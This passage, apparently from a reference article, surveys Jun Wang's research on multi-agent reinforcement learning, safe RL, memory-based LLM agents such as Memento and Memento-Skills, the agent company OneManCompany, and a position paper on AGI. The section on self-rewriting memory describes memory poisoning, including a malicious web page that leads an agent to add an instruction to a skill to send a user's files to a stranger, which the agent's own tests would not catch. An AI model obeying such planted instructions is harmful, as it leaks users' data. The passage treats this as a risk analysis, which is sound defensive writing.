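Kuba and colleagues proved that the team's expected reward never falls between updates and that the policies approach Nash equilibria. The proof applies to teams with a single shared reward, and it requires exact advantage values and a bound on the policy change in every state. A Nash equilibrium can earn less than the best possible reward. If two drivers earn 1 point when both keep left, 2 when both keep right, and nothing otherwise, both keeping left is an equilibrium because neither gains by switching alone.

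The steps guaranteed to improve the policy are also tiny, because the theory subtracts a penalty for changing it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty's multiplier is 39,600 times the largest advantage. Kuba and colleagues therefore tested two approximations: HATRPO, which limits the average policy change across states, and HAPPO, which only removes the incentive for large changes.

On three StarCraft II maps, the new methods, HATRPO and HAPPO, and their strongest rival, MAPPO, all won 100% of battles, so the results did not show which was better. Simulated robots whose limbs were separate agents, up to 17 for a humanoid, provided a better test. HATRPO and HAPPO scored higher than MAPPO and two other rivals on every robot, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. The gains shrank when the agents shared one network or updated in a fixed order.

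The reweighting becomes unstable over a long sequence of updates. If nine earlier agents have each become 20% more likely to take their recorded action, the tenth multiplies its data by 1.2⁹, or about 5.2. If each has become 20% less likely, the multiplier is about 0.13. To reduce this noise, *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) keeps the one-after-another scheme but limits both the accumulated multiplier and each agent's own change. It reports more stable results than MAPPO and HAPPO, which remains a standard comparison.

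### Keeping costs below a limit

A team of agents may crash into things to maximise its reward. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) adapted the sequential scheme to *safe reinforcement learning*, in which agents must keep a measure of unsafe behaviour below a set limit. Shangding Gu of the Technical University of Munich was joint first author with Kuba. Wang was again a co-author, and Yaodong Yang was again the corresponding author.

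Each agent i has a cost Cᵢ and a limit cᵢ, and its policy must satisfy

E[Σₜ γᵗ · Cᵢ(sₜ, aᵢₜ)] ≤ cᵢ

The left side is the agent's expected total cost over a run, with later costs discounted. In one test, a four-legged robot incurred a cost of 1 for each step in which it came within 1.8 metres of a wall or fell over. An agent's action affects only its own cost at that moment, but it can endanger others later. For example, a car that runs a red light can create a jam that causes an accident.

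The algorithm, MACPO, again updates the agents in turn. Each agent looks for the highest-reward policy that keeps its own expected cost within its limit, and it keeps the change small enough not to push any other agent over a limit. Gu and colleagues proved that the reward never falls and that the policies meet all the limits after every update.

The proof again requires exact estimates and a bound on policy change in every state. It also assumes that the first policy meets the limits, which an untrained robot's policy may well not do. The practical version estimates everything from samples and can exceed the limits, in which case it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. A simpler variant, MAPPO-Lagrangian, gives cost a weight in the objective, much as λ did for an advertiser's budget, and raises that weight while the cost is over the limit. It needs less computation, but *A Review of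 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it does not enforce the limits strictly.

Gu and colleagues tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on simulated walking robots and robot arms, with five training runs per task. Some policies started out unsafe, but both methods soon brought costs close to zero, while three methods trained without safety limits, including HAPPO, kept exceeding those limits. HAPPO earned the highest reward on every task, so the safer methods gave up some reward. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more than MACPO, though its costs were less steady early in training. The tests show that agents can learn to be safe with these methods, but those that start out unsafe do damage while they learn, which matters more for a real robot than for a simulated one.

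"Safe" here means only that the average cost stays within a limit. The limit of 0.2 that Gu and colleagues used for the four-legged robot would allow an unsafe first step in one run out of five. The designer must also know the danger in advance and be able to measure it, because the method doesn't protect against harms left out of the cost function. Keeping a language model's answers safe is harder partly because such harms are difficult to list.

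Researchers still use MACPO as a reference point. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers it. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) describes it among its baselines and cautions that, because of sampling errors and approximations, no particular run is guaranteed to stay within the limits.

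## Language-model agents and views on general intelligence

The robots and StarCraft soldiers in Wang's earlier work started with no knowledge and learned by changing their policy networks. An agent built on a large language model already has a great deal of knowledge, but retraining the model after every mistake takes a lot of computation. Much of Wang's recent work is therefore on ways for these agents to learn without changing the model.

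### Memento

The approach grew out of case-based reasoning, an old AI technique that solves a new problem by adapting a similar problem's solution. Wang and Siyuan Guo of Jilin University had used it in 2024 in DS-Agent, which reused solutions from data science contests on the website Kaggle. The same year, Wang worked with Haitham Bou-Ammar and others on a memory of past events for language models that handle very long texts.

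*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied case-based reasoning to questions that take a long web search to answer. Huichi Zhou, one of its two first authors, worked at both UCL and Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, and Wang's co-author Linyi Yang was at Noah's Ark.

Memento consists of two language models, a planner and an executor, and a *case bank*. Each case records a task, the plan for it and whether the plan worked. A new question goes through five steps:

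1. A retrieval rule selects cases from the bank.
2. The planner reads them alongside the question and writes a plan that divides the work into subtasks.
3. The executor carries out the subtasks with a search engine, a web crawler, a code runner and tools for reading images, audio and spreadsheets.
4. The planner checks the results and either revises the plan or gives a final answer.
5. The program marks the answer right (1) or wrong (0) and adds the new case to the bank. It keeps failures too, so that the planner can avoid repeating them.

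The retrieval rule treats the choice of a case as an action with a Q-value, the reward to expect if the planner works from case c in situation s with memory M. The aim is to maximise reward plus a bonus for variety, and the best rule is then a *softmax*, which picks case c with probability

μ(c | s, M) = exp(Q(s, M, c)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, M, c′)/α)

The sum is over all cases c′ in the bank. For example, if three cases have Q-values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and α is 0.5, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The mean field agents chose their actions in the same way, with the temperature T in place of α.

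The working system simplifies this by treating each plan as a single decision. Q is then the estimated chance that a case will lead to a right answer, which a small network learns to predict from the recorded 1s and 0s. If the network predicts 0.8, its penalty is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, when the plan works and −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, when it fails. The program takes the cases with the highest Q-values instead of drawing one at random. Four cases worked best in tests. Another version does not use this network and retrieves the past tasks most similar in meaning to the new one.

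Zhou and colleagues tested Memento on GAIA, a benchmark of about 450 questions that have short, checkable answers but can take up to 50 steps to solve. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the planner and o3 as the executor. Memento answered 70.91% of the validation questions on the first try and 87.88% within three tries. The case bank started empty and filled up over three rounds of the same questions, so on later tries the planner could draw on its earlier attempts. The score of 79.40% on the test questions is better evidence that learning carries over to new questions, because the bank then held only cases from the validation set.

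On the leaderboard of 26 June 2025, Memento ranked first on the validation set and scored one percentage point below the leader on the test set. These rankings compare agents built on mid-2025 models, so they don't show how Memento would rank among current agents.

The experiments support different estimates of how much the memory itself contributes. In one, the memory bank held cases from four sets of factual questions, and the test used three other sets. Memory added 4.7 to 9.6 points on these unfamiliar sets, though they were still factual questions that a web search could answer. In another, the agent went through the same questions five times. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.4% with the learned memory and from 78.7% to 84.5% without any case memory, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, probably the repeated tries.

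Memento also scored higher than DeepResearcher, an agent whose developers had trained the language model itself. But DeepResearcher used a small 7-billion-parameter model, while Memento used GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, so the comparison does not show that memory works better than training.

### From cases to skills

*Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), released in March 2026 with Wang as adviser, replaces the record of past attempts with a library of *skills*. A skill is a folder of instructions, prompts and working code. The system starts with five basic skills, such as searching the web, and edits the library itself:

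1. A router picks the skill most likely to work, or the system writes a new one if none fits.
2. The language model follows the skill and produces an answer.
3. A judge, also a language model, compares the answer with the correct one.
4. After a failure, a model reads the full record of the attempt, identifies the skill most to blame and rewrites its files. If that skill has failed too often, the system redesigns it or creates a new one.
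5. The system writes a test for the changed skill, restores the old version if the test fails, and tries the task again.

Choosing a skill is a retrieval problem like those Wang first worked on. On 140 artificial requests, the search formula BM25 ranked the right skill first 32% of the time. The figure was 54% for a standard router that compares meanings and 60% for one trained to predict which skill would work. On full tasks, the two routers' success rates were nearly the same, at 80% for the trained router and 79% for the standard one.

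The main experiments used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash and compared the full system with a static baseline, which retrieves and runs skills but never improves them. The experiment on Humanity's Last Exam used a sample of its 2,500 expert-level academic questions.

| Benchmark | Training questions | Test questions | Static baseline | Memento-Skills | Final number of skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
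| GAIA | 100 | 65 | 52.3% | 66.0% | 41 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 788 | 342 | 17.9% | 38.7% | 235 |

The gain of 13.7 points on GAIA amounts to about nine questions. A case study found that most skills improved in training were never used on the GAIA test, because its questions had too little in common. The gain of 20.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam is more convincing because the test was larger and its questions were grouped by subject, so a skill refined on one biology question often helped with another.

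The theory behind the system comes from an intermediate work, Memento 2. An agent with a growing memory may act differently each time it meets the same question, which breaks the Markov assumption if the state is only the question. Memento 2 makes the memory part of the state, which restores the assumption. Its main theorem is that learning then converges to the best retrieval rule. A second result limits how far the agent's expected reward can fall short of the best possible:

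shortfall ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² · (ε + δ)

R is the largest possible reward, ε is the language model's error when it adapts a stored skill to a somewhat different task, and δ is the error from retrieving the wrong skill. Both errors shrink as the library fills up. But the limit is loose for long tasks. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0 or 1, an agent can earn at most 10 in total, but the multiplier is 200, so the limit is informative only when the two errors add up to less than 0.05.

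*Memento-Skills* also contains comic office dialogues between a student, an engineer and a tenured theorist called "J". The initial may be a joke about Wang, but J is an invented character whose lines are not evidence of Wang's opinions.

### A company of agents

In *From Skills to Talent*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) moved from improving one agent to managing many. Zhengxu Yu and Yu Fu, the joint first authors, were at Noah's Ark, and Wang was the last author. Their system, OneManCompany, is structured like a business. The only human is the chief executive, and the founding staff are agents, including a human resources manager and a chief operating officer.

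When the chief executive requests a product, the operating officer divides the work into a tree of tasks. If no employee has a skill the project needs, the human resources agent searches an online "Talent Market" of ready-made agents and draws up a shortlist for the chief executive to choose from. Each recruited agent has its own instructions and tools, and can run on different underlying software from the other agents.

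A supervising agent accepts or rejects each piece of work, and tasks that depend on that work cannot start until it is accepted. If a problem remains after three rounds of review, it goes to a higher supervisor. Limits on time and spending ensure that every project ends, but do not guarantee its success.

Agents also have a performance review every three projects. An agent that fails three reviews in a row goes on an improvement plan. If it fails the next review, the system removes it, so removal takes at least 12 projects.

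In one trial, a team built a street-fighting game, and a human tester found that the characters' animation frames displayed incorrectly. The managing agents had a new skill created for cutting up the images, and the art agent used it to redo them.

On PRDBench, a set of 50 software projects, OneManCompany had a success rate of 84.67%, compared with 69.19% for the best earlier result. The projects cost $345.59 in total, or about $6.91 each. It is unclear how much of the lead comes from the organisation, because OneManCompany used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemini model, while the earlier results came from other models, such as Claude 4.5. Yu and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not measured the separate effects of reviews and other self-improvement methods.

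### The risks of a memory that rewrites itself

These systems improve by carrying lessons from one task to later ones, but they can carry mistakes over too. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, describe several ways this can happen. Repeated summarising can gradually distort a fact, a bad working habit can become a standard procedure, and an attacker can plant false information or instructions that the agent stores as knowledge. Such an error affects one answer in an ordinary search system, but in an evolving memory it persists and can build up.

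They propose checking each new memory for consistency before storing it, restricting who can read or change it, and reducing the weight of old entries over time. Their work is conceptual, so it does not measure how often these failures occur or how well the remedies work.

The test-and-restore step in *Memento-Skills* gives some protection against a bad rewrite. But the system writes the test itself, and the experiments measured only whether skills led to correct answers. If a malicious web page got an agent to add an instruction to a skill to send the user's files to a stranger, the answers would still be right, so the skill's success rate would stay high and nothing would trigger a repair. However, people can read and delete a skill stored as text far more easily than they can find harmful behavior in a model's weights.

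Agents can also draw wrong lessons from memory when no attacker is involved. *Learning Stateful Predictive Knowledge From Experience* (2026), for which Wang is a corresponding author, criticises agents that draw lessons from whole past attempts. In its example, an agent crosses a frozen lake where it sometimes slips sideways into a pit. After one lucky crossing, an agent that reviews the whole trip may conclude that a dangerous move is safe. The paper's alternative is to pool the results of several visits to the same spot and record what is likely to happen from there.

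On new maps with different odds of slipping, performance fell by 33% for agents that reviewed whole trips and by 16% for agents that recorded predictions for each spot. For harder tasks, the method trains these predictions into the model's weights, so Wang's group is also pursuing the retraining that Memento avoids.

His 2025 work with Bou-Ammar on safe answers addresses the danger in what a model generates rather than in what an agent stores.

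### Wang's own statements on general intelligence

In April 2023 the Chinese technology outlet Synced (机器之心) published an article by Wang, *UCL汪军呼吁创新* (汪, 2023), or "UCL's Jun Wang calls for innovation". He wrote it in English and used ChatGPT to translate it. He wrote that ChatGPT had led the public to believe that general machine learning and understanding would arrive soon. He found it exciting that large models seemed to develop some reasoning and common sense, but thought this raised more questions than it answered.

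Wang asked whether the new abilities were early signs of advanced intelligence or a naive imitation of human behaviour. He also asked whether making huge models larger could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or only to systems with limited abilities that looked intelligent on the surface. He urged researchers to do pioneering work and not just reproduce ChatGPT. The first item on his list was a new theory of machine learning that went beyond training for specific tasks.

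### The position paper

Three years later, Liao, Wang and colleagues argued that enlarging a single model will not be enough for AGI and that teams of specialised agents are the way forward. Wang is the fourth of five authors, listed at University College London. The thesis fits the interest in large groups of agents that he had set out in his Nanjing talk. He endorsed it publicly by co-authoring the paper, but the individual arguments may be his co-authors'.

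The paper defines AGI as optimal performance across a near-infinite range of tasks that matter to people. No human would meet this definition, which is far stricter than one of those the paper builds on, the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A single model could still be generally intelligent in the usual sense without ranking first on every benchmark.

The first premise is that real tasks fall into distinct families, each depending on only a few of the many features in the data. But writing a contract and diagnosing a fault both require reading, logic and knowledge of the world, so one model can apply what it learns from one to the other. Liao and colleagues accept that tasks overlap and say that overlap gradually reduces the advantage of specialists.

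The next argument, the "Average Trap", is that a single model has to compromise between tasks. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, and its errors on two equally common tasks are the squared distances of that number from 0 and from 2. The best compromise is 1, with an average error of 1, while two specialist models would have no error. A large network, however, has billions of adjustable numbers and can behave differently for different inputs. If one setting of those numbers suits both tasks, the model doesn't have to compromise. Elsewhere, the paper itself assumes a model large enough to fit all its training data.

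The third premise is that specialists need far less data. With N examples, D features in total, K specialists and at most d features per specialty, the errors are roughly

single model: N^(−1/D)  specialists: K · N^(−1/d)

With D = 20, d = 4 and K = 10, the specialists do worse with 10,000 examples (1.0 against 0.63) but better with 100 million (0.1 against 0.40). The comparison is uneven, because it lets the specialists use the simple structure within each family but assumes that the single model must learn the entire 20-feature space. According to the first premise, real data occupy only a small part of that space, and a single network could learn that structure too.

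A team also needs a router to send each task to the right specialist. The calculation above ignores routing errors, but choosing the right specialist can be as hard as the task itself, as when a doctor has to decide whether chest pain calls for a heart specialist. Liao and colleagues reply that agents can gather almost unlimited practice data by acting in the world. They also derive the best number of specialists, K, by balancing a term that supposedly falls as K grows against one that rises. But the first term as written is proportional to K, so it also rises unless adding specialists makes each one's job simpler.

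Finally, Liao and colleagues extend the argument from routing to teams of agents that pass work to one another. Errors can build up in these teams. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 60% of the time. They propose adding critics and votes to filter out errors before they spread. They acknowledge that teams of agents often fail today, and blame poor design. That may be right, but the theory is hard to refute if every failure counts as poor design.

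Liao and colleagues conclude that agent teams are the "inevitable successor" to scaling. Wang's own systems Memento and OneManCompany support only the more modest claim that organising models can add to scaling, not replace it, because both rely on large general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The distinction between one model and many is also less sharp than Liao and colleagues assume. They count the success of *mixture-of-experts* models as evidence for their theory, but such a model is a single network that sends each input to specialised parts of itself.

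*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), by other researchers, likewise holds that simple agents can be highly capable together, but it does not endorse building ever more agentic systems without constraint. Liao and colleagues call for cheaper research and better-designed teams. Their call to action does not show Wang's views on the dangers of AGI or on machine consciousness.
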